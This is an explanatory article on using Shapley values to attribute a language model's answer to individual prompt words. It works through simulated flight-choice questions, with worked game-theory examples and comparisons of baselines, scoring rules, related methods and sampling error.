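# Shapley-value attribution of prompt words in language models, and the influence of low-information words on their answers

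## Prompts, answer probabilities and the Shapley value

A language model is a program that continues text, and the text a person gives it is the prompt. Shapley-value attribution divides the model's response among the parts of the prompt. Each word, phrase or line break receives a positive or negative number, and the numbers add up to the response under study. The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's joint earnings among its members. Researchers apply it to prompts to learn which words affected an answer.

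Mohammadi (2024), in *Wait, It's All Token Noise?*, applied the method to simulated purchase choices. The fourth version, from 2026, has a new title and uses different models and a different way of scoring answers. Some of its findings also differ, so a result from one version may not hold in the other.

The 2026 version centres on a question about which of two flights from Chicago to Atlanta the respondent prefers. Flight A costs $200 and takes 5 hours, while Flight B costs $350 and takes 2 hours. The prompt ends with an instruction to answer with a single letter, A or B. A person's answer would depend on how much they value their time, and anyone willing to pay more than $50 to save an hour should take Flight B.

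Market researchers put questions like this to many people, varying the prices and features, and work out from the choices how much each feature matters to buyers. This is called conjoint analysis. Human panels cost money and take time, while a language model in the role of the customer (a simulated respondent) will answer as many versions of the question as the researcher writes. In 2024, Mohammadi described how a firm could test product designs, prices and advertisements on virtual consumers before launch.

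The studies in his 2024 review disagree about how far this works. Brand, Israeli and Ngwe found that GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, answered survey questions in ways consistent with economic theory. Tjuatja and colleagues found that popular models generally failed to reproduce the biases that people show in questionnaires. Gui and Toubia pointed out that changing the price in a prompt can also change the model's implicit assumptions about things the prompt leaves out, and the resulting demand curves look implausible. Whichever studies are right, a simulated choice is useful to the firm only if it depends on the flights rather than on details such as a line break after the question.

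### From a prompt to a score

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which may be words, parts of words, punctuation marks or single characters. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, a blog post on attribution methods, describes a language model as a classifier that takes a sequence of tokens and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. GPT-5's vocabulary has about 200,000 tokens. In the post's example, the input "Is this the Krusty Krab?" is eight tokens long, and the most likely next token is "No", at about 36%. Software then usually draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

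The flight question needs only one step because its answer is a single letter. In the 2026 version, the model Muse Glimmer gave "A" a probability of 0.438 and "B" 0.562, counting only the two permitted answers.

A researcher who wants to know whether this answer depends on the wording has to change the wording. Asking the same question a thousand times would give "A" about 438 times, give or take 16 or so, but all of the variation between answers comes from the random draw at the end. The model computes the probabilities from the prompt, and the prompt has not changed, so even a million answers would only estimate the probability of "A" under that one wording, which anyone running an open model can read off directly.

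In 2026, Mohammadi inserted zero-width spaces, which are invisible characters, after the question in a prompt. Four of them raised Muse Glimmer's probability of choosing Flight A from 0.438 to 0.531, making it the more likely answer, and a fifth lowered it to 0.500. He read these probabilities directly from the model instead of estimating them from sampled answers, so the changes were not due to sampling noise.

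The 2026 version measures such movements in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of "A" divided by the probability of "B":

$$\text{score} = \ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

A probability of 0.438 gives a score of ln(0.438/0.562), or −0.25. A probability of 0.531 gives +0.12. A score of zero means the two answers are equally likely, a positive score means "A" is more likely, and a negative score means "B" is more likely. The four invisible characters therefore changed the score by about 0.37.

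The score uses a logarithm because probabilities bunch up near zero and one. When the probability of "A" rises from 0.99 to 0.999, the odds in its favour rise from 99:1 to 999:1, and the score rises by 2.3. A similar-sized rise in probability, from 0.50 to 0.51, adds only 0.04. So when a model strongly prefers one flight, a change of wording can shift the score considerably while barely changing the probability. The 2024 version divided the probability of "A" itself, so its credits are in different units from those of 2026 and can't be compared with them directly.

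### Dividing a total among contributors

The zero-width spaces were a single change, so their effect did not have to be divided. Dividing the effect of a whole prompt among its words is harder, because the words act together and the effect of one may depend on the others. Cooperative game theory has a standard way to treat such problems. *Cooperative Games* (Serrano, 2007) starts from a set of players, calls any group of them a coalition, and takes as given what each coalition can achieve. The problem is then to determine what each player should receive when everybody takes part.

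Lloyd Shapley gave his answer in a paper of 1953, "A Value for n-Person Games". In a later and more accessible account, Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the value as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition that forms at random. Let the players arrive one at a time, in an order drawn by lot, with all orders equally likely. Each newcomer receives whatever the total gains at the moment of arrival. The Shapley value is the average of that gain over all the orders:

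$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{O}\Big[v\big(\text{pre}_i(O)\cup\{i\}\big) - v\big(\text{pre}_i(O)\big)\Big]$$

Here n is the number of players, O ranges over the n! orders in which they can arrive, pre_i(O) is the set of players who arrive before player i in O, and v(S) is what coalition S achieves.

For a prompt, the players are the pieces the researcher has chosen, such as words, phrases or line breaks. A coalition is a set of pieces that are present while all the others are absent. Its value v(S) is the score of that partial prompt minus the score of the baseline, in which every piece is absent (the 2026 version replaces each missing word with an underscore). Shapley warned in 1967 that giving each coalition a single number assumes that players measure their gains on one scale and can transfer them freely. This assumption is restrictive when the players are people, but not for a prompt,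 because its score is already a single number.

Many orders put the same pieces ahead of piece i, so one can also sum over coalitions and weight each by the number of orders that produce it:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S\,\not\ni\, i}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The weights make each coalition size, from no other pieces present to all of them, count for exactly 1/n of the average.

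The Shapley value is the only way to divide the credit that has four properties. First, the credits sum to the total, v(all), because in each order the gains add up to the change from the baseline to the complete prompt. Second, two pieces that add the same amount to every coalition receive the same credit. Third, a piece that never changes the score receives zero. Fourth, the credits are additive, meaning that when two games with the same pieces are summed, a piece's credit in the sum is the sum of its credits in each game. For example, the log-odds are log P(A) minus log P(B), so a word's credit for the log-odds is its credit for log P(A) minus its credit for log P(B).

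Shapley proved that only one rule meets these conditions. Sobolev's *Shapley value* lists three axioms instead of four because the first combines the requirement on the total with the requirement that a piece without effect gets zero. The proof takes the function v as given, so it doesn't show whether the researcher chose sensible pieces or a sensible baseline.

Machine-learning researchers used the Shapley value well before anyone applied it to prompts. In 2014, Štrumbelj and Kononenko used it to explain individual predictions by their input features, comparing each case with random cases from a data set. In 2017, Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP, a family of methods that measures each feature's credit relative to the model's average prediction. A single prompt has no data set to average over, so attribution for prompts needs a baseline prompt instead.

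### Three pieces in six orders

To illustrate the Shapley value, suppose a prompt has three pieces: the instruction to answer A or B (I), the price (P) and the word "costs" (C). The instruction alone raises the score by 1, so v(I) = 1. The other pieces have no effect without the instruction, so v(P), v(C) and v(PC) are all 0. The instruction and the price give v(IP) = 2, the instruction and "costs" give v(IC) = 1, and the complete prompt gives v(IPC) = 4.

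| Order of arrival | I adds | P adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, P, C | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| I, C, P | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| P, I, C | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| P, C, I | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| C, I, P | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| C, P, I | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 13/6 | 7/6 | 4/6 |

Each row sums to 4, and so do the three averages. The instruction receives 54% of the credit, the price 29% and "costs" 17%.

Two simpler measures use the same scores. The alone effect is how much a piece adds to the baseline score by itself. The removal effect, called the left-out effect in Mohammadi's 2026 version, is how much the complete prompt's score drops when only that piece is removed.

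| Piece | Alone effect | Shapley value | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction (I) | 1 | 13/6 | 4 |
| Price (P) | 0 | 7/6 | 3 |
| "costs" (C) | 0 | 4/6 | 2 |
| Sum | 1 | 4 | 9 |

The price does not seem to matter when it is added alone, but taking it out of the finished prompt lowers the score from 4 to 1. Both results are correct because they measure the price's effect in different surroundings, first with no other pieces present and then with all of them. Neither column adds up to the 4 points that need explaining. The removal effects add up to 9 because they count the same points more than once. The last 2 points need all three pieces, so they are lost whichever piece is removed.

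The Shapley value counts those points once and splits them. Of the score of 4, the instruction produces 1 point alone, 1 more requires both the instruction and the price, and the other 2 require all three pieces. The Shapley value divides each of these parts equally among the pieces needed to produce it. The instruction therefore receives 1 + 1/2 + 2/3, the price 1/2 + 2/3, and "costs" 2/3, which are the averages in the first table.

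So an instruction can receive more credit than a price on which three quarters of the score depends, because the instruction contributes to every gain and the price only to some. In half of the orders, the price is added before the instruction and contributes nothing, since the model does not yet have a question to answer with a letter. "Costs" receives its 2/3 in the same way. It contains no fact about either flight, but it still gets a third of any gain that requires it. In Mohammadi's 2026 version, the prices and travel times receive a minority of the credit. The answer could still depend heavily on the prices, so their low share does not prove that the model ignored them.

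The equal split follows from the rule of equal treatment, but other rules are possible. Shapley himself illustrated the contrast with a landlord who owns a cornfield and peasants who own only their labour. Nobody can produce anything without the field, much as no piece in the example has any effect without the instruction. If every peasant adds the same amount to the crop, the landlord's Shapley value is half the crop and the peasants share the other half. Under pure competition, each peasant would instead earn a wage equal to what the last worker adds at full production, which is the peasant's removal effect. With constant yields, this would leave nothing for the landlord. Both schemes describe the same farm and differ only in how they divide what land and labour can only produce together.

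Removal effects can also understate a piece's importance when another piece duplicates it. In another of Shapley's examples, some players hold a left glove, others hold a right glove, and a pair is worth a dollar. With one left glove and two right ones, removing either right glove loses nothing, because the other can replace it, but removing both loses the whole dollar. Each right glove has a removal effect of zero but a Shapley value of about 17 cents, and the left glove gets the remaining 67. Similarly, if a prompt tells the model twice, in different words, to reply with one letter, removing only one phrase at a time could make that instruction look unimportant.

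In a long prompt the three measures can even differ in sign. The flight question has 49 pieces in the 2026 version, and one of them is the $350 price of Flight B. For Muse Glimmer, this piece had an alone effect of −0.25, slightly toward "B", and a removal effect of +1.50, so in the complete question the high price of B pushed the answer toward "A", as it should. Mohammadi estimated its Shapley value from 1,000 sampled orders as −0.03, with a standard error of 0.02, which is hard to distinguish from zero. The large removal effect has little influence on this value because the Shapley value weights all 49 coalition sizes equally and the removal effect covers only one of them, so the 1.50 contributes about 0.03 to the average. The rest comes from prompts with at least one other piece missing. In the emptiest of these, underscores replace most of the other pieces, and little is left to show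 what the $350 is the price of.

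## Choosing the pieces, the baseline and the score

A placeholder other than underscores would probably have changed the credit assigned to the $350 price. The researcher defines the function v by choosing what counts as a piece, what replaces a missing piece, and which number to take from the model's output.

This problem arose before anyone applied attribution to prompts. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, pointed out that researchers use many different Shapley values despite the uniqueness result. Some retrain the model on every subset of its input features. Others keep one trained model and average its prediction over the values a missing feature is likely to have, given the features that are present. A third option is to draw each missing feature independently of the rest. These methods use the same formula with a different v, so they can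 give the same feature different credits. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, likewise found that subtle differences in the set-up led to large differences in the credits for a single prediction.

They suggested reading an attribution as a comparison. The credits explain why the model gave this output rather than the output it gives for some other input, called the baseline. For the flight question, the credits explain the difference between Muse Glimmer's score of −0.25 and its score for a row of underscores. A researcher who uses an empty prompt as the baseline is making a different comparison, and both sets of credits can be right.

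### The pieces

If the pieces are tokens, the researcher doesn't have to decide where to split the prompt. But models split text into tokens differently, so token credits may not be comparable between models. In his 2026 version, Mohammadi chose words instead. Researchers can write and change words directly, and every model receives the same ones.

Phrases are coarser pieces that require far fewer prompts and keep together words that are read as a unit, such as "costs $200", but they don't show how credit is divided within a phrase. Sometimes the right piece is a whole document. Mohammadi describes work by Ye and Yoganarasimhan, who divided the value of a model's summary among the documents it drew on so that the people who wrote them could be paid. That purpose doesn't require finer pieces. A piece can also be an edit to an intact prompt, such as replacing "Flight" with "Option", and the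 2026 version has a separate game for such edits.

The word game cuts the flight question by a few rules:

- A price or travel time forms one piece with its unit, so "$200" and "5 hours" are single pieces.
- Punctuation directly after such a value is a piece of its own, which keeps the value's credit separate from the comma's.
- Every other word is a piece, together with any punctuation attached to it ("prefer?", "A:").
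- Each line break is a piece.

Spaces don't count as pieces, because removing one would join the words on either side. The opening question therefore has 13 pieces (12 words and a line break), each of the two flight lines has 14, and the instruction has 8, for a total of 49. The same rules split a question about two hotels into 45 pieces and one about two smartphones into 40.

### What stands in for a missing piece

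In the word game, underscores replace only words and values. A missing line break, or a missing comma or full stop after a value, is deleted without a replacement, because an underscore in the comma's place would run into the price. With all 49 pieces absent, the model receives 42 underscores on a single line.

Underscores show the model that something is missing and roughly where. Deletion adds no odd characters, but it can change the meaning of what remains. Deleting "A or" from "Answer with a single letter, A or B." leaves "Answer with a single letter, B.", which is a complete instruction to answer B. Random tokens from the model's vocabulary also fill the gap, but any one of them may happen to mean something, so a single draw is not enough, and Mohammadi used five.

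None of these baselines is neutral. He notes that a model may respond strongly to a line of underscores and can guess missing words from the ones that remain. All three baselines also produce text unlike anything people normally write, which is an objection to the method as a whole.

Filling each gap with words that are likely given the rest of the prompt would make the partial prompts look natural. Mohammadi did not attempt this because the necessary probabilities are intractable to compute. It would also change what the credits measure. Once "costs" is present, a likely filler for the next gap is a price, so "costs" would get credit for the price's effect as well as its own. That combined effect may be worth knowing, but it differs from the effect of putting one word back into an otherwise unchanged prompt.

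### The score

The log-odds of "A" against "B" leave out every other reply the model might give. Across the 48 complete questions about flights, hotels and phones, the two letters together usually had more than 90% of the probability, but Gemma 4 12B, a Google model, gave them only 5.4% on one question. The log-odds still show which letter the model favours there, but if it could reply freely, it would most likely begin with something else.

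Log-odds also require access to the model's probabilities. Many commercial models return none, or only those of the few most likely tokens, and a letter missing from the list does not have a probability of zero. A researcher would then have to restrict the model to the two letters, sample many replies and count how often each letter appears.

The same model output can be scored as log-odds, as a probability or as a bare decision. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) examines whether these give matching explanations in logit regression, a standard statistical model of yes-or-no outcomes. An invented example shows that they can differ. Suppose the baseline has log-odds of −2, piece X adds 3, piece Y adds 1, and the two do not interact. The log-odds are then −2 with neither piece, 1 with X alone, −1 with Y alone and 2 with both, which correspond to probabilities of "A" of 0.12,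 0.73, 0.27 and 0.88.

| Score | Credit of X | Credit of Y | Y's part of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 3 | 1 | 25% |
| Probability of "A" | 0.61 | 0.15 | 20% |
| Decision (1 if "A" is more likely, otherwise 0) | 1 | 0 | 0% |

Y receives nothing in the last row because adding it never changes the answer, with or without X. A researcher who records only which flight the model picked is using that row's score, and would conclude that Y has no influence. That score is reasonable if only the pick matters, but it discards too much information to show what the model responds to.

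Another possible score is the log-probability of "A". It flattens out as "A" approaches certainty but not as "A" approaches impossibility, so it treats the two answers unequally. With the log-odds, swapping "A" and "B" only reverses the signs. However, the log-probability is defined for any output, including a whole paragraph.

### The attribute share

Forty-nine credits are hard to take in, so Mohammadi condenses them into one number, the attribute share. It is the fraction of all credit, counted without sign, that goes to the two prices and two travel times:

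$$q=\frac{\sum_{i\in\mathcal{A}}|\phi_i|}{\sum_{i\in N}|\phi_i|}$$

Here φ_i is the Shapley value of piece i, 𝒜 is the set of the four facts and N is the set of all 49 pieces.

The formula uses absolute values because credits toward "A" and toward "B" would otherwise cancel. For Muse Glimmer's answer to the flight question, the four facts received 0.19, −0.20, −0.03 and −0.37. These add up to −0.41, but their absolute values add up to 0.79. The absolute values of all 49 credits add up to about 7, so the attribute share is 11.2%.

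The calculation drops signs only after averaging over orders, so opposite effects can cancel. Suppose a price raises the score by 2 in half of the orders and lowers it by 2 in the other half. Its Shapley value is zero, so it adds nothing to the attribute share, even though it changed the score in every order. The same can happen to any other word, so the share may be too high or too low.

The facts' share of the credit also depends on the number of pieces. If all 49 pieces received equal credit, the four facts would hold 4/49, or 8.2%. If each fact received ten times as much as each other piece, the four would still hold only 40/85, or 47%. The prices can therefore each receive far more credit than any other single word and still hold a minority share together. Mohammadi calls the 8.2% plain arithmetic and does not use it as a threshold, since there is no reason to expect equal credits.

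Some prompts open with a description of the person the model should imitate. Each clause of the description counts as an additional piece, but the denominator of the share excludes its credit so that the share can be compared with the one for the same question without a description.

### How far the choices move the share

Mohammadi tested how much the results depend on the set-up by varying one choice at a time for a single model, Qwen 3.8 27B. His sixteen flight questions fill the four slots with every combination of $200 or $350 and 2 or 5 hours. The last two columns below compare the 784 credits (49 per question) with those in the top row. A rank correlation of 1 means that two sets of credits rank the pieces in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated.

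| Baseline | Score | Median attribute share | Credits with unchanged sign | Median rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underscores | Log-odds | 19.1% | | |
| Deletion | Log-odds | 24.6% | 71% | 0.67 |
| Random tokens, five draws | Log-odds | 19.4–23.3% | 71–75% | 0.58–0.65 |
| Underscores | Probability of "A" | 16.4% | 89% | 0.94 |
| Underscores | Log-probability of "A" | 24.2% | 87% | 0.94 |

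The facts' share of the credit stays between 16.4% and 24.6%, so for this model it matters little to that result whether a word is replaced with an underscore or deleted. The credits of individual words are less stable. More than a quarter of them change sign with a different baseline, though many of these are probably small credits whose sign is uncertain anyway. The two bottom rows also have an advantage, because they reuse the same model outputs and share any noise in them, while each new baseline needed new prompts. Even so, a claim that the facts hold about a fifth of the credit is better supported than a claim that a particular word pushed the answer toward "B".

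Grouping the words has a much larger effect. One variant replaces the 49 pieces with ten phrases: the question, the route, the two flight labels, the two prices, the two travel times, the instruction and the line breaks. Each price or travel time includes the words around it, as in "costs $200,". Another variant keeps the four facts separate and treats everything else as a single piece, either wholly present or wholly absent. The values in the third column of the next table are calculated by simple division.

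| Pieces | Number | Share if all credits were equal | Median attribute share | Middle half of the questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every word separate | 49 | 8.2% | 19.1% | 14.6–24.5% |
| Ten phrases | 10 | 40% | 40.8% | 35.8–44.1% |
| Four facts and one remainder | 5 | 80% | 64.7% | 53.9–71.9% |

Both groupings raised the facts' share on all sixteen questions. These shares can mislead unless they are compared with the equal-credit column. The 64.7% alone might suggest that the facts dominate the answer, and the 19.1% alone might suggest the opposite. By the medians, a fact receives two to three times as much credit as the average other piece when every word is separate. With ten phrases, a phrase containing a fact receives about as much as any other phrase, and with five pieces, a fact receives less than half as much as the remainder. The facts therefore receive the most credit relative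 to other pieces when every word is separate, even though their total share is smallest in that set-up.

Part of the rise comes from the surrounding words, whose credit now goes to the phrase that holds the price. Part comes from cancellation, since words with opposite effects partly offset each other once they are in one piece. The price's share can also rise because points that need several pieces together are split equally among them, and merging leaves fewer pieces to share those points. In the earlier three-piece prompt, the instruction, the price and the word "costs" received 13/6, 7/6 and 4/6. If the instruction and "costs" become one piece, the price adds nothing when it comes first and 3 when it comes second, so its credit is 3/2 and its share rises from 29% to 37.5%. Two points of the total need all three original pieces, and the price's portion of those points rises from a third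 to half.

Grouping does not always work in favour of the facts. Mohammadi gives an invented counterexample with one fact, a, and two other words, b and c:

$$v(S)=\mathbf{1}[a\in S]-\tfrac{1}{3}\,\mathbf{1}[b\in S]-\mathbf{1}[\{a,b,c\}\subseteq S]$$

Each bracketed term equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. So a adds 1, b subtracts 1/3, and the presence of all three subtracts another 1. The Shapley value splits that last loss equally among the three pieces:

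- a receives 1 − 1/3 = 2/3
- b receives −1/3 − 1/3 = −2/3
- c receives −1/3

The sizes add up to 5/3, and the attribute share is (2/3)/(5/3) = 2/5. If b and c instead form one piece, the loss splits two ways, so a receives 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 and the pooled piece receives −1/3 − 1/2 = −5/6. The sizes then add up to 4/3, and the attribute share falls to (1/2)/(4/3) = 3/8.

As before, pooling gives the fact a larger part of the joint effect of all the pieces. Here that effect runs against the fact's own effect, so the fact gets less credit. We can be sure that pooling the other words never lowers the facts' share only if the facts and the other words do not interact at all. In that case the fact credits would stay the same, and cancellation among the other words could only shrink the rest.

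The share also depends on which words count as product facts, even when the credits stay the same. Counting "flights", "costs", the option labels, the letters in the instruction and other content words along with the four facts raises the median for Qwen from 19.1% to 75.7%. These words are identical in all sixteen questions, so they can't explain why a model prefers one flight in one question and the other in the next. For a study of prices and travel times, it is more useful to count only the four facts.

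### Answers longer than one letter

Most prompts ask for sentences, which the log-odds between two letters can't score. One solution is to keep the model's original answer fixed and measure its log-probability after removing pieces of the prompt. The log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Because Shapley values are additive, a piece's credit for the whole answer is the sum of its credits for the individual tokens. However, a partial prompt may lead the model to give the same answer in different words, which lowers the score.

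*Shapley Value Attribution in Chain of Thought*, a 2023 blog post, examines which earlier numbers a later number depends on in the reasoning that a model writes out before its final answer. The pieces are the earlier numbers, with underscores replacing the missing ones, and the score is the log-probability of the later number. Changing the numbers one at a time can miss the influence of duplicates, as with the two right gloves. If the model uses the majority value among three copies of a number, the Shapley value gives each copy a third of the credit.

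Credit was more spread out for stronger models in one example sentence, though a single sentence is weak evidence for a trend. The spread was about as wide as an even split among 2.2 numbers for text-davinci-001, an early OpenAI model, and among 3.1 for GPT-4. The post's method sets negative credits to zero, then scales the rest to add up to 1 for each later number. This makes models easier to compare, but it hides the size of the total effect and any numbers that counted against the result.

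The orders in the Shapley formula concern only which pieces become visible first. A number revealed last still stands in its original place, and so do the words in Mohammadi's word game. This answers one reader of the post, who objected that Shapley values let pieces join in any order even though word order matters in language. A more serious limit, which the post acknowledges, is that the credits need not match the flow of information inside the model. They can indicate that a later number depends on an earlier one, but not that the model reached its answer through the written reasoning.

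Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, needed a single set of credits for a whole output, because they wanted to compare an answer with the model's explanation of it. Their measure, CC-SHAP, starts from the probability of each output token and computes a Shapley value φ_j for every input token j. It divides each value by the sum of all their sizes and then averages over the T output tokens:

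$$r_j^t=\frac{\phi_j^t}{\sum_i|\phi_i^t|},\qquad c_j=\frac{1}{T}\sum_t r_j^t$$

The division weights every output token equally, so a decisive word in the answer can count for no more than an "of" that would have appeared anyway. Suppose two input tokens have credits of 0.3 and 0.1 for one output token, and 0.001 and −0.003 for the next. The ratios are 0.75 and 0.25 for the first output token and 0.25 and −0.75 for the second, so the input tokens' averages are 0.5 and −0.25. The second input token gets a negative credit even though it raised the probabilities overall.

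CC-SHAP is the cosine similarity between the averages for the answer and the averages for the explanation. It is 1 when the answer and explanation draw on the input in the same proportions and −1 when they draw on it in opposite ways. On 100 problems about whether one sentence follows from another, the chat version of Mistral 7B averaged 0.18 and the base version −0.08. Even a score of 0.18 means little overlap. Parcalabescu and Frank call this measure self-consistency because a high value would not show that the explanation is a true account of how the model arrived at its answer.

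When probabilities are unavailable, a researcher can compare texts instead. *TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) deletes tokens from the prompt, has the model write a new answer each time, and scores that answer by its similarity to the original. It represents each answer as a list of word counts, with less weight on words that are common across texts, and takes the cosine similarity of the two lists. An answer with the same words in the same proportions as the original scores 1, and an answer with no words in common scores 0.

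This measure works with any model that returns text and needs no list of permitted answers. It can show which parts of a prompt keep an answer close to its original wording, but it is poor at showing which parts determine the content. "I would take Flight A" and "I would take Flight B" are almost identical by this measure, while a faithful paraphrase may score close to zero. Horovicz and Goldshmidt propose future work on scores that capture meaning better.

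TokenSHAP's estimate also departs from the Shapley value. For each token, it takes the average similarity of the combinations with the token and subtracts the average of those without it. Applied to all eight combinations of the three-piece prompt, this rule gives the instruction 2, the price 1 and "costs" 1/2, whereas their Shapley values are 13/6, 7/6 and 4/6. The credits add up to 3.5 instead of 4. The rule counts every combination equally, so medium-sized combinations have the most influence because there are more of them. Game theorists call the result the Banzhaf value. TokenSHAP then rescales the credits, which hides the shortfall.

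Horovicz and Goldshmidt inserted random words into prompts to check whether these received less credit than the original words. The average difference was 0.033, compared with 0.017 when they assigned credits at random. Random credits should show no difference in the long run, so much of the 0.033 could be noise.

*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) traces a single detail of an answer, such as a name or a year, back to the supplied documents on which the answer is based. For every token in the documents, the method stores a numerical representation of the text leading up to it. For the chosen token in the answer, it computes the same kind of representation from the question and the answer so far, then looks up the most similar stored entries. Each of these entries counts as a vote for the token that followed it in the document. A coalition of entries scores 1 if its vote produces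 the chosen token and 0 otherwise. The Shapley values for this kind of vote can be computed exactly, without sampling.

On QuoteSum, a data set in which people marked the passage behind each short answer, TokenShapley picked the right passage for 92.5% of the answers by Llama 3, a Meta model. A method that directly compares the model's internal representations reached 83.9%. TokenShapley can therefore locate the likely source of a copied detail. But the vote is a substitute for the language model, so the score does not measure how the model itself responds when text is removed. Xiao and colleagues also tested that response on news summaries by removing the sentences with the most credit. This lowered the log-probability of Llama 3's summary by 1.01, compared with 1.38 when the sentences were ranked by ContextCite, an earlier method that fits its credits to the effects of such removals.

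Under this vote, an entry can also receive positive credit only if its token is identical to the chosen token, because adding any other entry cannot turn the result in that token's favour. In the flight question, "$200" could therefore never receive positive credit for the answer "A", however strongly the price influenced the model.

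## Computing the values and their error

Once a researcher has chosen the pieces, the baseline and the score, each piece has one exact Shapley value. Calculating it requires scoring the partial prompt for every coalition. With n pieces there are 2ⁿ coalitions, because each piece can be present or absent, so adding a piece doubles the number of prompts to score.

Eleven pieces form 2,048 coalitions, few enough to run a prompt for each. Mohammadi did this in the 2026 version of his paper for the edit game on flights, whose pieces are ten changes of wording or layout and one change of price. The model scores each prompt once, and all eleven credits are computed from the same 2,048 scores. They have no sampling error because every coalition is scored. The flight question has 49 pieces, which form 2⁴⁹ coalitions, or about 563 trillion. Scoring them all at a thousand prompts a second would take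 nearly 18,000 years.

### Sampling random orders

The Shapley value is an average over orders, so a random sample of orders can estimate it, much as a poll estimates an average over a population. With T sampled orders, the procedure is:

```
repeat T times:
    draw a random order of the pieces
    prompt = baseline
    old = score(prompt)
    for each piece i in that order:
        put piece i back in its place in the prompt
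        new = score(prompt)
        record (new - old) as a contribution of piece i
        old = new
credit of piece i = average of its T contributions
```

Each piece gets one contribution per order. The spread of these contributions shows how far their average may lie from the exact value. If Δ is the contribution of piece i in order t, the estimate and its standard error are

$$\hat\phi_i=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Delta_i^{(t)},\qquad \text{se}(\hat\phi_i)=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_t\big(\Delta_i^{(t)}-\hat\phi_i\big)^2}{T(T-1)}}$$

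In the earlier three-piece prompt, the price adds 0, 1 or 3 depending on the order, with a standard deviation of 1.34 around its Shapley value of 7/6. A hundred orders would give a standard error of about 0.13, and ten thousand would give 0.013. Halving the error takes four times as many orders.

For Muse Glimmer's answer to the flight question, the "B." that ends the instruction had the largest credit, −1.30. Its standard error was 0.05 after 1,000 orders, so its sign and rough size are reliable. The near-zero credit of the $350 price had a standard error of 0.02, and reducing that error to 0.005 would take sixteen times as many orders.

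The best way to compare two pieces is to subtract their contributions within each order and compute the standard error of the differences, because contributions from the same order are not independent. The difference of 0.17 between the credits of the two travel times has a standard error of 0.04 by this method, so it is probably real.

The error in the attribute share has to be estimated differently because the share is a ratio of absolute values. Mohammadi resampled the 1,000 recorded orders 1,000 times, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the share each time. The middle 95% of the results fell between 9.8% and 12.4%, around the estimate of 11.2%. Absolute values also create a small bias. A piece whose true credit is zero will almost never have an estimate of exactly zero, and its error adds to the total whether it is positive or negative. These spurious amounts would be about three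 times as large with 100 orders as with 1,000.

Each order passes through 50 prompts, from the baseline to the complete question, so 1,000 orders pass through 50,000. Some of these are repeats, because all orders share the same first and last prompts, and there are only 49 prompts with a single piece present and 49 with a single piece missing. That leaves at most 46,100 different prompts per question, or about 2.2 million per model for all 48 questions about flights, hotels and phones.

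| Analysis of one flight question | Pieces | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| One change, with and without | 1 | 2 |
| Four facts and one remainder, exact | 5 | 32 |
| Each word masked in turn | 49 | 50 |
| Ten phrases, exact | 10 | 1,024 |
| Ten edits and a price change, exact | 11 | 2,048 |
| Every word, 1,000 sampled orders | 49 | up to 50,000 |
| Every word, exact | 49 | 563 trillion |

Grouping words into larger pieces is the simplest way to reduce the number of prompts, but it changes the facts' share of the credit, so a game with ten phrases does not estimate the 49-piece result. Someone who needs credits for single words can instead analyse a sample of the study's questions, as Mohammadi suggests, and report how they chose it.

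### Checking the estimate

Ten phrases are few enough to calculate their Shapley values exactly, which makes them a good test of the sampling. Mohammadi computed the exact values for Qwen's answer to the flight question and compared them with estimates from sampled orders.

| Orders | Largest error among the ten credits (log-odds) | Error × √T |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.21 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.071 | 2.2 |
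| 10,000 | 0.025 | 2.5 |

The last column is roughly constant, as expected if the error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders. At each sample size, all ten exact values lay within 1.96 standard errors of the estimates. These results are good evidence that the program and the error formula work, but they come from one question and one model. The contributions of 49 single words may also vary more than those of ten phrases.

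Computing exact values is infeasible for the 49-piece game, so Mohammadi tested the estimates by extending the run from 1,000 orders to 10,000. No credit changed by more than 0.063, and only one of the 49 fell outside its earlier 95% interval, compared with the two or three expected by chance. The test is a little too easy because the longer run includes the first 1,000 orders. A second run with entirely new orders would be stricter.

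Checking that the credits add up to the total, which is one of the defining properties of the Shapley value, can't detect a sample that is too small. Suppose a researcher draws a single order for the three-piece prompt, with the instruction first, then "costs", then the price. The contributions are 1, 0 and 3, which add up to the correct total of 4. But the price's Shapley value is 7/6, not 3, and the value for "costs" is 4/6, not 0. In any order, the scores between the first and the last cancel, so the contributions add up to the total, and so does their average over any number of orders.

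In Mohammadi's games, the words' credits summed to the total to within about 10⁻¹³. This rules out bookkeeping mistakes, such as crediting a contribution to the wrong total, but a calculation that added the words in only one order would also have passed this check.

### Errors in the scores

Using more orders doesn't correct errors in the scores themselves. In exact arithmetic, reading the probabilities of "A" and "B" directly gives the same log-odds as restricting the model to those two replies. For Qwen, the two methods differed by up to 0.31 on the 48 complete questions. Its score for a prompt also changed by up to 0.25 depending on which other prompts the software processed in the same batch. Computers round at each step of a calculation, and a different batch can change the steps and therefore the rounding. Mohammadi could switch off this dependence on the batch for the other three models,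 but the setting was not available for Qwen's architecture.

Muse Glimmer's scores were repeatable, differing by less than a millionth between methods. They were also coarse, because nearly all were multiples of 1/16. For example, the three scores in the test with zero-width spaces were −4/16, 2/16 and 0. A true effect smaller than 1/16 may appear as zero or as a full step of 1/16, and repeating the measurement gives the same result every time. Qwen's scores also moved in steps of 1/16, and the two Gemma models' scores moved in steps of 1/32 and 1/128.

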